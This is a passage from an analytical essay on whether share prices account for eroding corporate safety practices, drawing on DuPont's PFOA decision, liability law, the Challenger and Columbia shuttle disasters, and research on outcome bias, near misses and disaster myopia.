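The firm in the example saves $0.5 billion a year through its cuts. Its shareholders gain as long as the cuts raise the yearly probability of a $40 billion accident by less than 1.25 percentage points, since $0.5 billion is 1.25% of $40 billion. Within that limit, the firm is worth more even though it is more dangerous, and investors who marked its shares down would be misjudging their own interests.

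DuPont faced a choice of this kind in 1984. It used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, and had just learned that the chemical had reached the drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. Its executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it and build an incinerator to cut the emissions, or keep using it without one. They chose to do without. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstructed the costs from internal company documents:

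| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Building and running the incinerator | $19 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbours, on a deliberately low estimate | $369 million |
| Legal sanctions that DuPont later paid | About $100 million |

DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion in sanctions, nearly all of it between 2005 and 2017. At the 9.8% discount rate Shapira and Zingales used, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth only about $31 million in 1984. A manager who cared only about shareholders would therefore have bought the incinerator only if the chance of detection and punishment was above 19%. At a 10% chance, doing without it left shareholders $9 million better off on average, and left the neighbours $369 million worse off if the incinerator would have prevented all the harm.

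Shapira and Zingales doubt that the chance looked as high as 19%. They list four unlikely events that led to the sanctions, including a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies taking the neighbours' side, and note that four independent events with a probability of 50% each would all happen only 6% of the time. But this calculation covers only the route by which DuPont was caught. There may have been others, so the overall chance could have been higher. The 19% threshold also leaves out any reputational loss. If investors had expected one worth another $100 million in 1984, the threshold would have fallen to about 9%.

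Slow contamination also differs from a crash or an explosion, which everyone sees at once and which brings costs within days. Shapira and Zingales point out that the threat to a firm's reputation deters best when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain. A firm that neglects maintenance can't count on a thirty-year delay, but it can still gain if an accident is unlikely enough or if most of the harm would fall on other people.

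### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what their shares are worth but do not owe the company's debts. Suppose an accident at the $100 billion firm would cost society $1,000 billion. Its shareholders can lose at most $100 billion, and the other $900 billion falls on victims, taxpayers, lenders and insurers. If safety cuts raise the yearly probability of the accident by one percentage point, society's expected loss grows by $10 billion a year and the shareholders' by only $1 billion. If those cuts save $2 billion a year, the share price should rise, although society is $8 billion a year worse off.

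The price in this example correctly measures what shareholders stand to lose, which is a tenth of the harm. It would be the same if the possible harm were $10,000 billion, because the shareholders would already have lost everything. Share prices are therefore least informative about the accidents that would matter most to everyone else.

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. The part it could not pay does not deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a firm takes on activities it should avoid and takes too little care in the ones it chooses. His example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses and spends too little on its safety.

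Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the problem as a choice of how much care to take. Society wants the level of care x that minimises

x + p(x) × h

where x is also the cost of that care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that care, and h is the harm. Someone with assets y instead minimises

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

because the payment can't exceed y. A person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm faces an expected liability of $1,000, against expected harm of $10,000. Cutting the chance by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1,000 to society and $100 to that person.

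Whether safety spending benefits shareholders depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability a firm pays for any accident it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose damages would be the firm's only cost from the $1,000 billion accident, and spending $1.2 billion a year would keep its probability at 0.5% instead of 1.5%. Under strict liability the spending saves shareholders only 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so they are better off without it. Under negligence it frees them from liability, so they avoid an expected loss of 1.5% of $100 billion, or $1.5 billion, and are better off with it. Negligence has the same advantage in Shavell's model, but only if courts can tell whether the firm took proper care.

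Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive. If insurance covers $15 billion of the original $40 billion loss and the premium stays the same, a year of erosion costs shareholders $0.25 billion instead of $0.4 billion. If the insurer notices the erosion and charges for it, the premium rises by $0.15 billion and shareholders bear the full cost. Shavell likewise found that insurance leads firms to take proper care when insurers can observe what they do, and weakens the incentive when insurers cannot. Much erosion involves practices like operator training, which Shavell thought insurers might struggle to judge, whereas they could easily check whether a firm had installed a safety device.

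Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to buy enough insurance. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that he would never have had to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory. If the firm in the example had to insure the full $1,000 billion, a fair premium would rise from $5 billion to $15 billion a year as the probability went from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the share price would then reflect society's loss. But Shavell warns that such a requirement can shut out parties who can't afford the premium, even though their activity is worth its risks. Full cover also removes the insured firm's reason to take care if insurers cannot observe how careful it is.

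A legal cap on damages has the same effect as a lack of assets, even for a firm that could afford to pay in full. If the law limited damages to $10 billion, the extra percentage point of risk would add only $0.1 billion a year to the firm's expected damages. Shareholders would still bear losses other than damages, such as a destroyed plant or lost customers. NASA's indemnity left Thiokol's shareholders in much the same position.

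### When courts and legislators shifted the cost

Several changes in American law have tested whether this matters in practice. A 1980 law known as Superfund makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, but a subsidiary may go bankrupt before it has paid. Courts in some parts of the country used to hold a parent company liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in United States v. Bestfoods that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting plant.

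Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants elsewhere. The newly protected plants increased their toxic emissions into the ground by 5% to 9% over the next five years. Their output did not rise noticeably, but they made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes that reduce pollution. The effect was concentrated among the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's argument implies, and plants without a parent company showed no increase.

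Parent companies with many plants in the affected regions also gained in value. Around the oral arguments in March 1998, their abnormal returns were 0.82 to 1.48 percentage points higher than those of less exposed parents. Akey and Appel think investors worked out the result from the judges' questions, which would explain why there was no detectable effect when the court ruled in June. The evidence is somewhat fragile, because the gain appears over seven and twelve trading days but not over the three days around the arguments. The gain also combines relief from the cost of old pollution with the prospect of spending less to prevent new pollution. Still, the study shows that investors paid more for firms that were about to pollute more.

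A 2008 ruling shifted costs in the opposite direction. It made certain clean-up costs harder for companies to escape through bankruptcy, which left their creditors to bear more of them. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that bond prices fell and interest margins on loans widened at firms that released the chemicals concerned and were close to bankruptcy. Those firms also cut their pollution, which lenders now had a reason to care about because they might have to pay for it.

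A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to insure against damage that their own assets would not cover. Insurers set premiums partly by each driller's safety record, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms produced less after the law and that their environmental record improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. This is the favourable case in Shavell's analysis, where the insurer can observe care well enough to charge careless firms more.

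These cases all involve pollution, where costs are more frequent and easier to estimate than those of a rare disaster. They support the claim that investors and lenders respond to the losses they expect to bear, and show that a firm can become more harmful while its share price correctly rises.

### Looking for a lasting trace

If investors notice lasting erosion and price it correctly, the shares fall once and then earn normal returns on average. In years without an accident, the example firm's shareholders earn about 0.6% more than they would at a firm with no accident risk, which makes up for the 1.5% chance of losing 40%. The erosion should therefore show up as a share price that is low compared with the firm's profits.

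If investors overlook the erosion, the price stays too high and returns are too low, by about 0.4% a year in the example. A researcher would struggle to detect that shortfall because a single share's return can easily vary by 24% a year for unrelated reasons. It would take about 14,000 firm-years of data, or 1,400 firms with eroding safety practices followed for ten years, for the shortfall to be twice its standard error.

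*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that a firm's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises. This is some of the best evidence that poor safety affects share prices before any disaster. But the paper also found that injuries increase when a firm has more debt or its cash flow suffers, and financial trouble itself lowers a firm's value. Everyday injuries also cost money every year, so investors can see their effect in the accounts without estimating any probabilities.

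Cohn, Guo and Wang later found that firms with worse safety records from before the COVID-19 pandemic had lower and more volatile returns in its early months. The pandemic made poor workplace safety more expensive than anyone had reason to expect in 2019, so even a share price that was correct then would have fallen. The lower returns therefore don't show that investors had ignored the safety records.

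Savings also make this view harder to test. Cutting safety spending saves money but adds risk, so a firm's share price may rise, fall or stay the same. Unless researchers estimate the savings and the risk separately, any of these outcomes is consistent with the view that prices are right.

### Probabilities too small to check

The formula requires the probability of an accident, which nobody can measure directly when accidents are rare. A firm with a yearly risk of 0.5% has a 95% chance of avoiding an accident over ten years. A firm with three times that risk still has an 86% chance, so a clean record hardly distinguishes them. Even a group of ten firms with the same risk would have no accidents in ten years 61% of the time at the lower risk and 22% of the time at the higher one.

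Investors can price a risk correctly without knowing its exact probability. An investor who thinks 0.5% and 2.5% equally likely can simply use 1.5%. But investors may have little basis for choosing the range. If one puts the added risk at 0.1 percentage points a year and another at 5, the first should take 0.4% off the value of the firm for ten years of erosion and the second 20%. Both figures come from the same formula, and a few years without an accident would refute neither. Investors could err in either direction, so this does not prove that they underestimate the danger, but it weakens the claim that their estimate is correct.

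Studies of many firms can still test the view, because it implies that share prices should react to warnings with known dates by small amounts, in proportion to the added risk. If an accident becomes more likely by the same amount at two firms, the share price of a firm that stands to lose 40% of its value should fall ten times as far as that of a firm that stands to lose 4%. An order to repair a hazard should have a mixed effect, since it ends the savings from putting off the repair but also removes some of the danger. Whether anyone got hurt should matter only through the bills that follow and what the event reveals about future risk. A near miss, an event that luck or a last defence kept from becoming an accident, should therefore lower the price if it exposes the same fault an accident would have.

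An event study can detect small price reactions if it pools enough of them. With normal daily variation of 1.5% and a two-day window, a sample of about 220 warnings would give an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.4%. If a much larger sample showed no fall after warnings about lapses that had clearly raised the risk and saved the firms little money, it would be hard to argue that prices had counted the danger correctly.

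## The view that outsiders cannot see safety eroding

A share price can reflect only what traders know or suspect. However sensibly investors reason about risk, if they never learn that a firm's safety checks are weakening, the price will not move until an accident reveals it. Thiokol's investors seem to have been in that position before the Challenger accident. But NASA knew about the problem with the seals and kept flying, which suggests that the danger was hard to recognise even from the inside.

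### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts how she reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. She had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to the schedule. Instead she found managers and engineers following the rules, and going through the same five steps again and again:

1. Engineers found damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of possible danger.
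2. They officially acknowledged the danger.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

Because the engineers had originally expected no damage to the O-rings, Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, considers the first decision to accept damage the critical one. Once the next flight had succeeded, that decision became a precedent, and engineers compared new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Each step was small, and nobody noticed how far they had moved from that design. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people sincerely come to see a departure from the standard as normal rather than knowingly take a reckless gamble.

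The pattern of damage to the space shuttle's O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, made the problem easy for engineers to discount. Sometimes they traced the damage to a minor cause, such as a piece of lint, fixed it, and then saw several flights without damage. In January 1985 a shuttle came back with the worst damage so far after three nights on the launch pad at about −7°C. Engineers suspected the cold but thought such weather was unlikely to return, so they did not hurry to collect temperature data. By the middle of that year the O-rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers had introduced a procedure that positioned the rings better but made erosion more likely, so they were reassured when the damage matched their predictions. They also believed that a second ring would hold if the first failed.

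Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, was much harsher. A ring had failed in a test when cut three times as deep as the erosion, and NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a new bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its expected load, it has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. He compared relying on earlier successes to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejects that comparison because the engineers had done calculations and believed them. But Feynman had examined the calculations and found that they rested on a fitted curve from which actual erosion could easily differ by a factor of two. The engineers could have been sincere, as Vaughan says, and still have had poor grounds for their confidence.

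The organisation also filtered out doubts as they moved up the hierarchy. At the lowest level of the pre-launch review, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day. By the top level, this had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. External safety inspectors visited infrequently and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy because it hid how serious the problem was without anyone having to conceal it.

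Vaughan's difficulties show how little an investor could have learned. She had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents that the investigation had made public, yet she did not discover until the thirteenth month that the supposed rule violations she was studying had complied with NASA's rules.

Not everyone accepts this forgiving account. The Rogers Commission thought that managers had suppressed information about the argument on the eve of the launch, and Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most vigorously, complained to Vaughan that she made the engineers "sound like puppets". Investors would have been equally ignorant whether managers hid the danger or no longer saw it, but the remedies differ. A disclosure rule can force managers to publish a worry they are hiding. If they have no worry to disclose, the rule would have to require the raw measurements, such as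 the depth of erosion after each flight.

### Drifting towards the boundary

Vaughan explains how one organisation lost sight of a fault. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offers a general model of why firms move towards unsafe work. He pictures the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to reduce their workload. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary. People constantly try small changes in how they work and tend to keep the ones that save money or effort. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they last.

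Staff can move towards the third boundary without noticing, because hazardous plants have several layers of defence and, as Rasmussen points out, breaching one of them has no immediate visible effect. Suppose a plant has three independent defences that each fail on 1% of days, and an accident happens only when all three fail on the same day.

| Defences still in use | Chance of an accident on a given day | Average time between accidents |
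|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2,700 years |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | About 27 years |
| One | 1 in 100 | About 100 days |

Removing the first defence makes the plant a hundred times more dangerous, but it will probably run for another decade without an accident. Anyone who judges its safety by its accidents will see no change. The managers may not see one either, because different departments often weaken different defences. In Rasmussen's diagram of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and harbour berths had each made decisions that contributed to the capsizing, and none could easily see how these decisions combined.

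Rasmussen does not measure how fast firms drift or how many do. He supports the model with reports on accidents such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, but accident reports cannot show how often firms under the same pressures stay well inside the boundary.

### What 24 successful launches could show

An outsider who knew nothing about O-rings could still count launches. The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster before Challenger were quite weak evidence of safety, though they sound like good evidence.

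Suppose the true chance of losing a shuttle was either 1% or 4% per launch. Both figures are realistic. Feynman reports that working engineers estimated the chance at roughly 1 in 100, and that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights had failed, about 4% of them. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, but the shuttle had two boosters, which brings the figure back to about 4%. If launches are independent, the probability of 24 successes in a row is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, at the lower rate and 0.96²⁴, or about 38%, at the higher.

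| Record | Probability at 1% | Probability at 4% | Which rate the record favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 successes | 0.79 | 0.38 | 1%, by about 2 to 1 |
| A failure on the 25th launch, taken alone | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4%, by 4 to 1 |
| 24 successes and then a failure | 0.0079 | 0.0150 | 4%, by about 1.9 to 1 |

An investor who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would, after the clean record, have thought the safer rate only about twice as likely as the other, and put the risk of failure on the 25th launch at about 2.0%. After that launch failed, the investor would have thought the higher rate more likely and put the risk for the next launch at about 3.0%. It would have taken 98 successes in a row to make the safer rate twenty times as likely as the other.

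A count of successes is even worse at revealing erosion. If the risk had climbed steadily from 1% on the first launch to 4% on the 24th, the chance of a clean record would still have been 54%. A clean record would have been only 1.4 times as likely if the risk had stayed at 1%.

NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Feynman remarked that at this rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The engineers' estimate was 1 in 100, a thousand times higher, yet the 24 successful flights before Challenger gave hardly any basis for choosing between the two. That record was less than 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'. With the Challenger failure included, the record was nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

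Feynman collected estimates of the risk of failure for the main engines alone. NASA management put it at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. An investor who asked about the risk would have received a different answer depending on whom he reached, and he would have been more likely to reach management. Feynman thought the managers might have been trying to reassure the government to secure funding, or might really have believed their figure.

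He also saw better evidence than the number of successful flights. If the chance of disaster is not tiny, a reasonable number of flights will produce faults and near failures, and engineers can estimate the risk from those. NASA had this evidence in the eroded O-rings, but investors had only the number of successful flights.

### Hindsight and the missing firms

Anyone who reads the files after a disaster knows which fault to look for. In 1985 Boisjoly wrote a memo warning of "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the shuttle's booster joints. According to Vaughan, "catastrophe" was also an official NASA category for the consequences of a part's failure, and more than 700 other shuttle parts had the same classification as the boosters. Even an investor who had obtained the memo would have had to work out why the booster joints deserved more concern than the other parts.

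Investigators can unintentionally make the warning signs before an accident seem clearer than they were. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference on the eve of the Challenger launch, but the Rogers Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. It also examined the pre-launch risk charts for the boosters but not those for other components, where Vaughan found the same language of "acceptable risk".

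Feynman partly guarded against this by studying the main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Originally, two sample engines were supposed to run for twice as long as NASA wanted to certify. When turbine blades cracked, NASA abandoned that margin and set the limit at the running time at which it had found the earliest cracks. Some then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman judged this deterioration closely analogous to what had happened with the boosters. Without an accident, it would have attracted little attention. By contrast, he found no sign of declining standards in the shuttle's flight software, where the checking was of the highest quality.

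The same problem affects comparisons between firms. Suppose 100 firms have let their safety practices erode and face a 1.5% chance of an accident each year, while 900 careful firms face a 0.5% chance. Over ten years, about 14 of the first group and 44 of the second will have an accident. A historian who studies only the accidents will miss the 86 firms whose practices eroded but who had no accident. An investor who had correctly identified all 100 and sold their shares would have looked wrong about those 86.

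This makes investors' inaction before Challenger easier to excuse, but weakens the case studies behind the theory. If most organisations under pressure normalise some deviations, finding the pattern before a disaster is weak evidence of how much the pattern raised the risk. A proper test would have to compare firms that had accidents with firms that did not.

### Some warnings were public

The argument that outsiders cannot see safety eroding is much weaker for BP's refineries, or for Boeing after the first 737 MAX crash, because the warnings in those cases were public.

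NASA's second shuttle disaster is also harder to excuse. By the time Columbia was lost in 2003, the Rogers Commission's report on Challenger had been public for over sixteen years. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how NASA had again come to accept recurring damage, this time from foam that broke off the fuel tank. The commission had recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but gave it no such authority, and local safety staff still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Although an outsider could not have judged how dangerous the foam was, they could have asked who funded the safety staff.

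A more specific warning came in December 1990, when Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck gave NASA a report on problems with the foam and with weakly bonded heat-shield tiles. As Paté-Cornell recounts in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, the report put the risk of losing a shuttle because of the tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight and attributed 85% of that risk to 15% of the tiles. It shows that analysts from outside the agency could identify a weak point and estimate the risk twelve years before the Columbia accident, at least when they had access to the engineering data. The report did not forecast that accident itself, in which the foam struck the leading edge of a wing rather than the tiles.

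Investors can also leave public information unread because reading it would cost them more than they would gain. In the case of the $100 billion firm whose shares should lose 0.4% of their value for a year of erosion, an investor with $10 million in shares could avoid a loss of at most $40,000 by discovering the erosion first, which would not pay for many weeks of an engineer's time. An investor with $1 billion in shares could save $4 million, but only by selling before the price fell. Most shareholders may therefore have good reason to ignore inspection reports, even though the reports are free. This is a weaker claim than the view that outsiders cannot see erosion, and it fits BP better.

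### What should move the price

If investors lack information about safety, share prices should react when that information comes out. The first report of a serious hidden fault should lower the price even if nobody has been hurt, and a second report of the same facts should have no effect. An accident should lower the price by more than its direct cost if it exposes a fault that investors had not known about, and by less if they already knew.

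The view that prices already count the risk correctly also implies that old news should not matter. The two views make different predictions about what happens when facts that insiders knew but had not announced are published. The price should not change if it already reflected those facts, perhaps because some traders had found out, but it should fall if investors did not know them.

If prices moved when someone merely repeated public facts in a more prominent place, that would count against both views in their simple form. This might happen when mining companies have to repeat their public safety records in financial filings, and it would suggest that investors could have seen the problem but had not looked. If prices stayed flat even after investors had plainly noticed a clear, new and serious warning, ignorance could not be the reason.

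## The view that people judge safety by outcomes

BP's shares hardly moved relative to the market on the day of its record fine. Ignorance cannot explain this, because the US government had announced the violations publicly. Perhaps investors dismissed the news because no new disaster came with it. On this view, people judge safety mainly by results, so they consider a firm safe until it has an accident and reckless afterwards, even if its practices stayed the same and only its luck changed.

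### Good decisions and lucky ones

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by the risk known at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it in five experiments. In the first, 20 undergraduates read about 15 medical decisions and rated the thinking behind each one from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died.

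The students had all the relevant information the physician had, so knowing the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of his decision. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, they still rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

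Students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the description included, so the third experiment used simple gambles. Forty people judged a man who could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

The last experiment comes closest to an investor's problem, because it asked 111 students whether they would trust someone else with a decision about money. The students imagined that a classmate had twice chosen a deck to draw a card from, and that both of them won $20 if the card was red and nothing if it was black. One deck was half red, and the other was a mystery. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck held few red ones, but was a mistake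 after a red card. Yet students trusted the classmate more after the mistaken switch than after the sensible one. Of the 29 whose classmate switched after a win and won again, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose classmate switched after a loss and lost again, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The original samples were small, but the finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after success than after failure, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The original differences were probably smaller in part because the students saw both versions and some repeated their earlier answers. Even people who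 said that outcomes should not count rated the successes 0.64 standard deviations higher, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

Baron and Hershey point out that judging a decision by its result makes sense when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. In their example of space-shuttle accidents, someone who knows only that a shuttle has exploded can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly. Most investors are in roughly that position after an accident, so a fall in the share price does not prove that they are biased. If the accident changed the minds of people who already had the facts, that would be evidence of bias.

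### Lucky escapes

Near misses separate danger from harm because the fault is real but nobody is harmed. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked a group of students and a group of NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one. Their ratings of the manager who failed differed significantly from their ratings of the other two.

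In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same information about failures, but added a final paragraph about near misses for only one group. People who learned of near misses tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. An investor might likewise estimate the odds of an accident correctly but not feel worried enough to sell.

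Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from the 1970s suggesting that people who escape flood damage by luck are more likely to let their insurance lapse. Expertise may not help much. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss.

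But near misses do not always reassure people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of evacuations in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. The researchers found no sign that this false alarm had made people ignore the warnings about the next hurricane, Fran.

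Managers can influence how people interpret a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on a study of problems during NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010, which found that NASA was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders stressed safety. Investors usually hear about a near miss from the company, if they hear about it, and the company has a strong incentive to say that its defences worked.

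### Years without a disaster

Bank lending can show whether professionals make this kind of mistake with large sums at stake. After the international debt crisis began in 1982, eight of the ten largest American banks each disclosed loans to five troubled countries that together exceeded the bank's equity. At three of them, the loans were more than twice the equity. *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) attributes such lending partly to disaster myopia, a tendency to underestimate the probability of rare and very large losses. People lower their estimate as time passes without a loss, and eventually they treat the probability as zero.

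Guttentag and Herring trace this to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a disaster seems less likely as memories of the last one fade. They also ignore any probability below some low threshold, because they can't attend to every danger. An investor who follows 200 companies also has limited attention, and is more likely to spend the day on quarterly profits than on a 1% risk of an explosion.

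Some decline in the estimate is reasonable, however. Take again the investor who thinks a yearly accident risk of 0.5% and one of 2.5% equally likely. If the risk stays constant, Bayes' rule gives the correct estimate after a period without accidents:

| Years without an accident | Probability that the risk is 0.5% | Estimated yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 60% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 73% | 1.0% |

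This investor's estimate cannot fall below 0.5%, whereas disaster myopia would eventually take it to zero. But an investor who had also thought a risk close to zero possible would end up with a lower estimate. Guttentag and Herring admit in a footnote that Bayesian reasoning can lead to the same behaviour as disaster myopia when disasters are very far apart. They also concede that nobody can prove a bank took excessive risk when the true probability is unknown, even after the disaster, so their hypothesis is plausible but hard to refute.

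If the firm's safety practices are eroding, even a careful investor's estimate falls while the true risk rises.

Competition does not reliably correct the error of judging safety by outcomes. A bank that charges borrowers enough to cover a rare disaster loses business to banks that ignore the danger, and the careless banks may survive for decades. In every year without an accident, a fund manager who avoids a firm that is saving money on safety will also probably do worse than rivals who own its shares.

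Guttentag and Herring add that people have less reason to study a rare danger if they expect to get out quickly when it appears. Shareholders may be especially likely to expect this because they can normally sell in seconds. However, they cannot all sell before the price falls, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Thiokol 13 minutes after Challenger broke apart.

### What an accident adds

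An accident has a date, victims, pictures and usually a company to blame. The date gives newspapers a reason to run the story and analysts a reason to revise their forecasts that day. Victims and pictures make the danger easy to recall, and investors who know which company is responsible know which shares to sell. Erosion by itself has none of these features. The 439 new wilful violations that OSHA cited came with a date and a culprit, but it is hard to picture a defective pressure-relief system that has not yet failed.

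These features do not guarantee a lasting penalty, since the Lion Air crash had all of them and Boeing's shares soon recovered.

Voters also respond more to disaster relief than to prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US government spending on natural disasters with election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though the study estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. This gives politicians an electoral incentive to favor relief over preparedness.

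Voters' behavior is only indirect evidence about investors. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses little by being badly informed, while an investor who misjudges a company loses money. Disaster relief also goes to people who have just suffered a loss and may vote out of gratitude, whereas nobody can identify the houses that would have flooded without a new levee.

The more direct evidence on share prices concerns press coverage. Simply comparing accidents that received more and less coverage would be misleading, because the worst accidents attract the most reporters and also cost the most. In *Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Outcomes*, a study of chemical explosions around the world between 1990 and 2005, Laguna and Laude (2009) addressed this problem by using two influences on coverage that they considered unrelated to the damage. These were how newsworthy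 the firm already was and how much other news competed for space that day.

Laguna and Laude found that when pollution, casualties and the type of firm were the same, heavy coverage reduced shareholders' losses in the first few days, and the market reacted negatively to it only in the long term. They conclude that investors were slow to recognise how much the publicity would damage the firm's image and the public's trust in it.

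This supports the outcome view only in part. Prices responded to publicity as well as to the harm, but if publicity worked by catching investors' attention, it should have made losses in the first days larger. Laguna and Laude argue that more coverage does not necessarily bring more attention from investors. A simpler explanation for the later losses is that customers who read about an explosion may take their business elsewhere.

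### Would other traders correct the mistake?

None of the people in these experiments was trading shares, and the classmates and the $20 in Baron and Hershey's card experiment were imaginary. The results for NASA staff and professional risk experts make it harder to dismiss the bias as a beginner's mistake. A more important difference between a market and a survey is that a few well-informed traders with enough money can push a market price towards the right level, whereas a survey counts everyone's opinion equally.

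They will do so only if it pays. If other investors overlook the erosion at the $100 billion firm, someone who sells its shares short gains an average of only 0.4% a year, before the cost of borrowing them. That gain is tiny compared with the normal swings in the share price. The accident that would prove the short seller right probably won't happen within ten years, and few funds would wait that long.

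Traders have a much stronger incentive to correct a mistaken price after an explosion. If the price has fallen 5% too far, a trader can buy the shares and may earn the difference within weeks. Pricing mistakes about slow erosion should therefore last longer than those about a recent accident. But the absence of a sharp fall before an accident is poor evidence for outcome bias, because a correct price would hardly have moved either.

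### Telling outcome bias from correct pricing

Near misses offer a better test. Suppose the same kind of faulty valve releases gas at two otherwise identical plants owned by different companies. At one, the wind carries the gas out to sea. At the other, the gas drifts over a town and kills people. Each release reveals a risk with expected future losses of $100 million for shareholders, and the second also brings $300 million in compensation and other costs. If investors price the risk correctly, the first company should lose $100 million in value and the second $400 million. If they judge by outcomes, the first will lose little or nothing and the second may lose more than $400 million.

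If people judge safety by outcomes, market penalties should follow casualties more closely than risk. But deaths also bring lawsuits, which could explain the same pattern. To support this view, a researcher has to show either that the loss in market value per casualty exceeds what the firm will have to pay, or that warnings without casualties affect the share price too little for the risk they reveal.

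Prominence should also matter, so a front-page article that only repeats an old inspection report should lower the share price. The fall would be weaker evidence of this if the article also drove away customers or prompted a regulator to act, because the firm would then have suffered a real loss.

Disaster myopia also predicts that the same warning will move prices more in the year after a major accident than ten years later, when fewer investors remember the accident. But regulators and juries may be harsher soon after a disaster, so a proper test would need to compare warnings that expose firms to similar legal costs in both periods.

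## Whether investors react to safety violations when nobody has been hurt

News of a serious violation that has injured nobody should not affect share prices if investors judge safety only by outcomes, but should lower them if investors had not known of the problem. If prices already reflect the risk correctly, they should fall only by as much as the news raises the estimated risk. BP's record fine in 2009 barely moved its share price, but that was a single case. Studies that pooled many announcements have sometimes found that prices fall.

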